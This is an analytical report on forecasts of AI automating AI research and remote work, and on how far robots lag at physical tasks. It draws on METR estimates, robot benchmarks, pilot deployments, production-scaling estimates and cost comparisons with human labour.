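Making a field's employees 1.7 times as productive doesn't make the field advance 1.7 times as fast. Some progress comes from training on more chips, which AI assistance does little to speed up. The rest comes from better methods, but finding them takes chips for experiments as well as researchers' time. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

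Suppose half of all progress has come from growth in training compute, and the other half from methods that improve with the square root of staff productivity. The numbers are only illustrative. If *p* is how many times more productive the staff have become, and training compute keeps growing as before, then:

speed of the field = 0.5 + 0.5 × √p

If staff were 1.7 times as productive, the field would move only about 1.15 times as fast. Staff would have to be nearly six times as productive for the field to move 1.7 times as fast.

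This may also explain how very large claims by Anthropic's employees could fit METR's estimate. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Putting 12 into the formula gives a field moving about 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

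There are good reasons to doubt workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher surveyed said that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average answer for Claude Mythos Preview was four times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, trusts the upward trend more than the size of the numbers, because software engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier study, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

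Measured gains are smaller, but they may be too low. METR's latest experiment with developers estimated speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) explained in February that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the sample probably lacked the people whom AI helps most. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

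### Short horizons on real research tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do inside an AI company. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI succeeds at real research tasks of different lengths. Naam finds that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

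By contrast, projecting METR's horizons from current ECI scores gives lengths 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's projection is more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection implied.

Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers timed. METR's task lengths reflect generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If AI companies' tasks are measured in experts' time, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. But tenfold is the upper limit of that adjustment, and Naam considers the remaining gap important.

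AI can also speed up research without completing long tasks alone. METR was told that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that the autonomous ones will soon matter more. A researcher who delegates dozens of ten-minute tasks a day could work much faster, even if no AI could take over the job. So Naam's figures and METR's doubling can both be correct.

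The slow growth is a bigger problem for the short timelines. A company can't dismiss its researchers if its AI needs help every 15 minutes, and at the pace Naam reports, it would still need help about that often at the end of 2027. Researchers may be giving better models harder tasks, though, so a horizon that barely grows could hide real improvement. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of old requests. Until it or another company does, Naam's data is the best public reason to doubt that fully automated research is a year away.

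Naam also questions what caused Anthropic's acceleration. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR had access to private data that the two economists lacked, but its redactions prevent outsiders from settling the disagreement.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The short timelines for TED-AI depend on repeated gains, with each better system making the next one arrive sooner. But AI could double the speed of research once and then do little more. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, whose economic model METR introduced in July 2026, treat AI's ability to speed up research as a separate question from how strong that effect must be for the acceleration to sustain itself.

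Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling in the efficiency of training methods takes six months, and each doubling doubles the amount of research AI can do per month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the next two take nine and 13.5 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

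The feedback is weaker while people still do part of the research. An AI that becomes twice as good at coding doesn't double the output of a team that spends most of its time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. The doubling at Anthropic could be an early stage of self-sustaining acceleration or a one-time gain from a very good assistant, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which.

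Lifland and colleagues have a partial answer. Their straight-line projection of research taste assumes no further acceleration, yet still reaches a SAR by the end of 2027. That date could be right even if the loop doesn't sustain itself, as long as the recent pace continues. Their forecast for TED-AI is more vulnerable to the objection because it requires very rapid progress after the SAR arrives.

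### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, have pointed to another missing ability, learning on the job. People become useful at work largely through this kind of learning. A new employee finds out which client always complains, why the last project failed and what the manager means by "soon". A language model learns mainly while its developer is training it. A company can give it documents and notes from earlier work, but using it for six months doesn't by itself make it better at the job.

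This objection applies to both research and office work. An AI researcher has to remember which of last year's experiments were misleading, and an accountant has to remember how a particular business operates. Tests made up of separate projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, don't measure this kind of memory.

Defenders of short timelines can reply that a model that keeps good notes and can read thousands of pages in a minute may not need to learn as people do. Developers could also retrain it regularly on a company's files. The definition of TED-AI allows three months of preparation before the AI starts work, which helps their case. Written records will still miss much of what employees know but have never put into words.

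Another reply is that automated researchers would find a way to make AI learn continuously. That may be true, but it assumes that AI can automate research before it has this ability. If learning on the job is essential to good research, human researchers will have to solve the problem before the SAR is possible. Patel's own view has changed since he raised the objection, and thezvi describes him as one of the people moving towards shorter timelines after METR's report.

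### From AI research to everyone else's job

Forecasters disagreed about this long before any sign of acceleration. In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil publicly discussed on the forum LessWrong when AI would be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were about 4, 13 and 40 years away, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063, respectively.

Three years later, Kokotajlo and his colleagues give TED-AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028, so he still finds his original date plausible. Cotra now works at METR and, having read her colleagues' report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". That judgement is about AI research and doesn't commit her to a new date for remote work.

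Erdil argues that remote work requires many skills that AI research doesn't teach. An AI researcher can often run an experiment and see within days whether it worked, but a negotiator may learn only after months whether a concession was wise. A manager may never learn whether a different candidate would have been better. Much of the relevant experience is private, scattered across firms or unrecorded. A superhuman AI researcher would be excellent at designing ways to learn from data about this experience, but it would still have to get the data, some of which takes time to produce.

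Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR at some point in 2027 and think TED-AI may well exist before that year is over, so in many of the futures they consider likely, the last step from SAR to TED-AI takes only months. That could happen only if AI needed far less practice in each occupation than people do, or could practise in realistic simulations.

The freelance results give some support to both sides. The Remote Labor Index covers fields such as architecture, animation and product design, which have little in common with AI research. Its scores have risen quickly, so improvements at AI companies are reaching other fields. But the index leaves out negotiation, management and most of the other work where Erdil expects slow progress.

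## How far behind is physical work?

By Dingel and Neiman's count, at least 63% of American jobs would remain if AI could do every remote job. Many of these jobs consist of moving, lifting, fixing or cleaning things. Robots are much worse at this work than software is at remote work, but the gap varies greatly by task. In some warehouses, robots already pick and move goods with more than 99% reliability, but as of February 2026 no robot had come close to assembling flat-pack furniture.

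### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old. This pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, has several proposed causes.

Physical work is harder to automate partly because of evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, whereas people have done algebra for only a few thousand years and find it hard. Because nobody notices how they pick up a cup, programmers couldn't write down the rules for it. Modern AI learns from examples instead, but people have written down a great deal of what they think and almost nothing about what their hands do.

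Contact with objects is another difficulty. *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's assessment of robots (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Once it touches the glass, the result also depends on weight, friction and how hard it squeezes, none of which a camera can measure directly.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in physical work. A coding agent can run a program, see it fail and try again thousands of times a day. If a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep up and fetch another before it can try again, and if it drops a patient, the patient may be seriously injured or die.

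None of these causes makes robots permanently worse than people. Companies can pay for more data, and engineers can build better hands and touch sensors. The harm that mistakes can do is harder to remove, because it limits how quickly anyone can test a robot where it might hurt someone.

### How a robot learns

Most of the best results in handling objects now come from robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the approach to RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023.

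Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet. They then train it on episodes, which are recordings of a robot doing one task, often while a person operates it by remote control. Each episode links an instruction and the camera's view to the movements that followed, so the model learns to produce movements from words and images. Finally, they fine-tune the model with demonstrations of the exact task they want, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's partners repeat this last step. One of them, Almond, spent four days working this way to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly.

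In one test, RT-2 moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in its robot recordings. It had learned to recognize her from internet data, but it needed the robot recordings to learn how to move a can. No ready-made collection of such recordings is comparable to the text of the internet.

Robots have much less training data than language models. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one of Meta's Llama language models with robot datasets, the largest of which has about a million episodes. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so they would need 750 million hours to read 15 trillion. According to *The Physical Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the robot model GEN-0 learned from 270,000 hours of manipulation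 data, and the collection was growing by 10,000 hours a week. On these figures, the text is almost 2,800 times larger, and at that rate the robot data would take more than 1,400 years to catch up.

This is a crude estimate. An hour of video and joint movements contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, and a robot model that can already recognize a cup may need much less practice than the comparison suggests. Developers also have several ways to get more data.

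- **Simulation** is cheap and safe, and it works fairly well for walking and navigation. Stanford's review warns that simulations often miss the complexity of real places and favour situations that their designers prepared for. Developers still need a lot of real data to check them against.
- **Video** of people at work is plentiful. The humanoid maker 1X derives its robots' actions from a model trained to generate video. But a video of someone tightening a screw doesn't record how hard they turned it.
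- **Fleets** of working robots could record as they go. If 100,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce 750 million hours in just over a year. Much of it would show the same few actions, though, and customers would first have to want that many robots.

Another option is to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. The Chinese carmaker XPeng and several universities trained a model called GroundingPI to locate objects precisely before it learned any movements. IT之家's *小鹏联合北大、港大等发布 GroundingPI 预训练模型，感知模块综合跑分超过 GPT-6 Astra* reports the developers' claim that a system built on it did better with 50% of the demonstrations than a rival did with 75%. That reduction would be useful, but it is small compared with a gap of several thousandfold, and the result comes from simulation.

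### Fourteen tasks, graded

Videos are a poor guide to what robots can do, because companies choose the best attempts and often speed them up. Rivière and Denain therefore looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and transfer on 14 tasks, and gave each task one of five grades. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most of the robots now in factories, and assessed the best robot for each task, whatever its shape.

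| Grade | Meaning | Tasks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
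| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in real settings, within a limited area or scope | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but of the 11 tasks that consist mainly of handling objects, only picking and placing had.

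Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly as much as 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows and retrieves items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than a person. Their surroundings make reliability easier to achieve, since Vulcan works in an area without people and hardly moves, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right spot.

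Robots are worse at sorting packages on a conveyor belt, though the task looks similar. The humanoid maker Figure released an unedited hour of video of its robot doing this, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker. At 95% accuracy, a shift of 1,000 packages leaves 50 mistakes for someone to correct, compared with one at 99.9%.

Success rates fall further when a task needs precision. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that makes robot foundation models, showed a robot opening a lockbox and a door with a key for the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges that test everyday skills. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and the company's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average across the challenges. The closest demonstration to furniture assembly was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in place while a person did all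 the screwing, and it could handle only one type of plank.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but buyers can often accept that. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person does in five hours, so two can do the work of one person's eight-hour shift. A home robot can take half an hour to fold the laundry and still save its owner time.

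Adding robots doesn't make up for an inability to apply learned skills to new situations. Physical Intelligence recorded under nine hours of demonstrations for most of its Robot Olympics tasks. A factory that repeats one task all year could easily record that much for each new robot, but an electrician meets different wiring in every old house and can't spend a day recording demonstrations before each repair. If a robot can handle only the lock it was trained on, a purpose-built machine will usually do the job better.

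More demonstrations don't always make up for varied conditions. Google DeepMind's shoelace-threading robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000.

Some evidence suggests that transfer is improving. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model in about 104 homes, then had it tidy homes that weren't in the data. It did almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes, though it often failed at the first attempt. A later model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms after seeing folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), which relays the company's own account. These results show familiar skills working in a new room or on a new machine, but a robot that could replace a tradesperson would also have to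 do tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it.

The roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics is impressed by how quickly robots completed his challenges. But he says the biggest remaining bottleneck is reliability and safety, for example when a robot is moved to a different table with different lighting (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Scientific American).

### What has changed since February

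General-purpose language models, developed mainly for knowledge work, have recently become some of the best robot controllers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks results across many robot benchmarks. In late November, two language models led its index, ahead of every model designed for robots. The best system's relative score had risen more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

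The ninefold rise that Playground reports is in a system's odds of beating π0, a Physical Intelligence model from 2024. If those odds rose ninefold to 104 to 1, the chance of beating π0 went from about 92% to only 99%. The improvement would look larger against a stronger opponent, but neither comparison shows how much work the robot can do. A better measure of that is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. Progress has accelerated, although Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

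The language models' strengths are uneven. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well when a task required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialised robot models had the opposite problem. Astra briefly ranked first because enough of the tasks rewarded knowledge, and a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

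By 1 December, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led RoboDojo's simulation ranking with an average success rate of only 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

A test of language models on a simulated humanoid shows the same weakness. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised ten household and industrial tasks, five times each, and could keep only its own notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. It mastered a toy piano and an abacus, and all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes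 in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model placed a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers.

Anthropic found that pairing a language model with a specialised robot model works far better than letting the language model control the arm directly, but worse overall than using the robot model alone. The best current language models preserve most of what the robot model can do, whereas earlier ones cancelled out most of it. The strongest language models helped only with tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself.

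Some of the slowness may be easy to fix. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by the robotics group Robocurve, in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same model but better control software, its successes rose from five out of ten to all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, though a person would need only a few seconds.

AI is much better at the knowledge work involved in robotics. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how to connect to a robot dog and program it, and finished the tasks about 20 times faster than the quickest human team had. Ilie and colleagues stress that this is far from solving robotics.

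### Demonstrations, pilots and paid work

Much of the news about humanoid robots is still about demonstrations. In a training warehouse, Tesla's Optimus has picked up a trash bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but it didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin or walk anywhere with it. Figure's video of its robot sorting packages for an hour is stronger evidence because it was continuous, though Rivière and Denain knew of no real workplace where the robot did that job.

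Pilots test robots in less controlled conditions. In February, Physical Intelligence and Weave Robotics had a robot handle laundry at a cleaning business, where it ran without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and if the interruptions are scattered, someone has to stay available the whole time.

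Frequent interruptions can remove the benefit completely. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) reports a test of four freely available robot models on the same equipment. The best moved objects at 5% of human throughput, and a person had to step in about every four minutes. If each intervention took one minute, one supervisor could keep five such robots running, but together they would do only a quarter of what the supervisor could do by hand. These models were not the best in the world even in April, so the result is better evidence of how much supervision robots can need than of what the best robots can do.

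By October, Physical Intelligence's partners were using its models in many industries. One partner, Actor, has a wheel loader with nobody in the cab filling a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah. But Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet, even though investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Its partners' willingness to try the models is therefore weak evidence of what customers would pay for them.

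Robots earn money from simpler work. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the results were acceptable. Agility's humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). In both cases the robot handles nearly identical objects in a fixed place.

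The same tracker ranks the Chinese makers Unitree and AgiBot first in humanoid shipments, but a shipped robot isn't necessarily doing a job, since laboratories and other developers buy them too. The Chinese battery manufacturer CATL offers more direct evidence of humanoids at work. It says humanoids in its factory connect flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. Flexible cables are very difficult for robots to handle, so this would be a considerable achievement if independently confirmed.

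Newer projects are at an early stage. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists an 18-month US Air Force contract to test Digit in aircraft inspections and reports that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have begun competing with Google DeepMind on models for humanoids.

### Time horizons outside software

Time horizons may be a poor way to compare software and robots on the same scale, because they vary widely between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that other domains show exponential trends similar to the one in software, but at different levels. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of hundreds or thousands).

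If robots followed a steady trend, a simple formula would give their lag. Let *R* be how many times shorter the robots' horizon is than the software horizon, and *D* the time it takes the robots' horizon to double. The time robots need to reach today's software level is:

lag = D × log₂(R)

If the robots' horizon is 1,000 times shorter, they need about ten doublings. That takes a little over three years if the horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest for software, but ten years if it doubles once a year. Nobody has a reliable value of *R* or *D* for physical work as a whole. METR's regular tests are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and robot benchmarks change too often for a long, consistent series.

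Task length may also be the wrong measure. One DYNA robot ran for 24 hours without help and folded more than 850 napkins, with a 99.4% success rate. METR wouldn't count this as a 24-hour task, because it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The robot worked at about 60% of human speed, so each napkin would take a person about a minute. Turning a key takes a person a few seconds but is much harder for robots than folding a napkin. Success on physical tasks seems to depend more on the precision required and on how much the objects vary than on how long a person would take.

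Software has similar exceptions. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of a test of simple computer tasks that took people less than two minutes. AI systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of them, although they could search long documents in seconds. Physical tasks vary even more, so an average horizon for "physical work" would be a poor guide to any particular job.

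### A care worker's tasks

Home care is a useful test because it combines housework, physical contact and conversation. The grades below come from Rivière and Denain where they assessed the same task or a similar one.

| Part of the job | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans; some transfer to new homes | Validated in lab |
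| Tidying and making the bed | Some transfer to new homes, but often not at the first attempt | Validated in lab |
| Cleaning the kitchen | Robots load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none has done the whole job | Significant limits in lab |
| Taking out the trash | No robot has taken the bag from its bin and closed it | Significant limits in lab |
| Getting pills out of a packet | Small-object tasks are the nearest comparison | Significant limits in lab, by analogy |
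| Cooking a simple meal | Robots cook single items after people prepare the ingredients | Early research stage |
| Taking the client through a large building | Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers at an airport | Pilot deployment |
| Washing, dressing and lifting the client | Not among the 14 tasks | No grade |
| Keeping records, arranging visits | Software can do much of this without a robot | Knowledge work |

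A robot that stayed in the client's home could take all day to do the laundry, so its slowness would matter little. But each home would need its own robot, while one care worker visits several people in a day.

Bathing and lifting are harder to plan for because the client may be in pain, confused or unwilling, and a mistake could break a hip. A chart in Stanford's review, adapted from one by the robot maker Agility, places eldercare among the settings that demand the most dexterity and safety. The review predicts that humanoids will help carers with lifting, mobility and delivering medicine, but won't completely replace them.

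An average failure rate would be a misleading guide to when robots could replace home carers. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Even if that rate fell to 10%, a client who couldn't get out of bed alone would still need a human carer if lifting was one of the tasks robots failed. Robots could save carers many hours of housework well before they could take over the whole job.

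### How soon robots could catch up

Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially when two new language models account for most of the change. The projection is still plausible, because scores on software benchmarks have often risen from very low to very high in about a year.

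The designer of the Robot Olympics now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. He shortened his estimate because robots did useful things in demonstrations much sooner than he had expected. He still allows for a long wait between a demonstration and a product, because Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

These two forecasts are compatible because robots could pass most of today's benchmarks in 2027 and still be unsafe to leave alone with a frail person in 2032. Six years is also his minimum for a useful home robot, so it isn't an estimate of when robots could do every manual job.

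Current evidence shows that robots can't yet do most physical work. It doesn't support predicting when they will by adding a fixed number of years to a forecast for knowledge work, because the lag is close to zero for some warehouse picking and unknown for bathing a patient. Estimating a date for most physical labour would require evidence of how well robots do unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places without new demonstrations. Developers have published very little of this evidence apart from a few results on laundry and tidying.

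## How long would it take to build enough robots, and could AI shorten that?

Even if a robot could do most manual work as well as a person tomorrow, replacing people in most jobs would still take years, because companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build every robot. About 160 million Americans work, and at least 63% of their jobs, or roughly 100 million, can't be done from home. Even generous estimates put the world's output of humanoid robots in 2026 at around 100,000.

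### Current production

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output for Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Time for output to double, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

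The trend for humanoid robots is less reliable than the trend for four-legged robots. It starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, whereas customers use four-legged robots for inspection and security.

Counts of humanoids also differ widely. A research firm put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), but an industry body claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Companies disagree about what to count. Unitree, for example, objects to its rival Agibot including robots on wheels (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026). The same article puts manufacturing at only 13% of humanoid use and entertainment at 34%. Forecasts for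 the whole year range from just over 50,000 to the 100,000 or more that China expects to make (Global Times, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*).

### How fast output could grow

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to replace manual workers and money was no obstacle. They looked for similar shocks in the past and compared growth before and after each one. The last column divides the growth rate after the shock by the rate before it.

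| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
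| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber and drones. Drones are the most robot-like product in the table, and their growth accelerated least, so the range may be optimistic. Output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, and applying the range to that growth gives a doubling every five to eight months. Output of popular products usually grows more slowly in peacetime. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, gives solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as examples of goods that doubled about every two years.

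The first delay comes from setting up factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. They would need roughly 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which is a small workforce by car industry standards.

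Parts are a tighter limit, particularly reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers each year, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Tesla aims to build 20,000 of its Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice what today's reducer supply could support under Denain and Rivière's assumptions.

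Suppliers can expand because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think that if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Market forecasts are lower, presumably because forecasters don't assume such a capable robot. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports that Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoids in 2030.

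### From yearly output to a workforce

If factories make *P* robots in the first year and output grows *g*-fold each year, the number built after *n* years is:

total = P × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

If makers started at 100,000 robots a year, they would take about ten years to build 100 million if output doubled annually, and about seven if it tripled. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Years if output doubles annually | Years if output triples annually |
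|---|---|---|
| 100 million robots that don't wear out | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Output starts at 50,000 | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| Target of 10 million robots | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Target of 1 billion robots | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| Each robot lasts three years | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Each robot lasts one year | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Each robot replaces three workers, so 33 million are enough | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Each robot replaces half a worker, so 200 million are required | 11.0 | 7.5 |

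The growth rate matters far more than the disputed shipment figures, since halving the starting output adds a year or less. Lifespan also makes little difference at first, because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new. It matters more later, when keeping 100 million robots at work would take 33 million replacements a year if each lasted three years.

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, factories make about 200,000 humanoids a year when the surge begins. Reaching 1.5 to 3 million a year in three years means roughly doubling output each year, and reaching 5 to 10 million means tripling it or slightly more. They project only three years ahead, but the table assumes that industry keeps up the same pace for much longer. In the tenth year of doubling, factories would make 51 million robots, more than half the number of cars the world builds now. Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale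 up?* that many large companies have sustained growth of 30% a year. At that rate, reaching 100 million would take about 22 years.

Todd is more optimistic about converting car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing 1,500 kilograms, while a humanoid weighs about 80. Even if conversion wasted half of that capacity, the factories could make nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps reaching that rate in under five years. This calculation assumes that robots are no harder to make, per kilogram, than cars. But a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now, so the weight of cars that factories produce is a poor guide to how many robots they could build.

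### When a robot is cheaper than a worker

Todd estimates that maintenance would cost a third of a robot's price each year, which over a three-year life adds up to the price again. If the robot works 20 hours a day for three years, it works 21,900 hours. Let *P* now be its price, *c* the hourly cost of computing and *s* its speed as a fraction of a person's. Electricity adds about $0.03 an hour, so the cost of work that would take a person one hour is:

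cost = (2P / 21,900 + 0.03 + c) / s

A $30,000 robot working at human speed costs about $2.77 an hour, excluding computing. If it works at a quarter of that speed, the same amount of work costs about $11. The next table shows the highest price at which a robot is still cheaper than a worker, assuming computing is nearly free. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the $30 wage for an American worker, and the $2 wage is an illustration for a poorer country.

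| Robot's speed | Worker costs $30 an hour | Worker costs $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | $328,000 | $22,000 |
| A quarter of a person's | $82,000 | $5,000 |

So robots could save money in the United States many years before they do where wages are low. But computing costs could make them more expensive than workers even in the United States. Todd estimated these costs at up to $10 an hour initially, based on the prices of an early reasoning model. At $10 an hour, a robot working at a quarter of human speed would use $40 of computing to do what a person does in an hour, so it couldn't undercut a $30-an-hour worker even if the hardware were free. He expects AI improvements to make computing costs negligible within six years.

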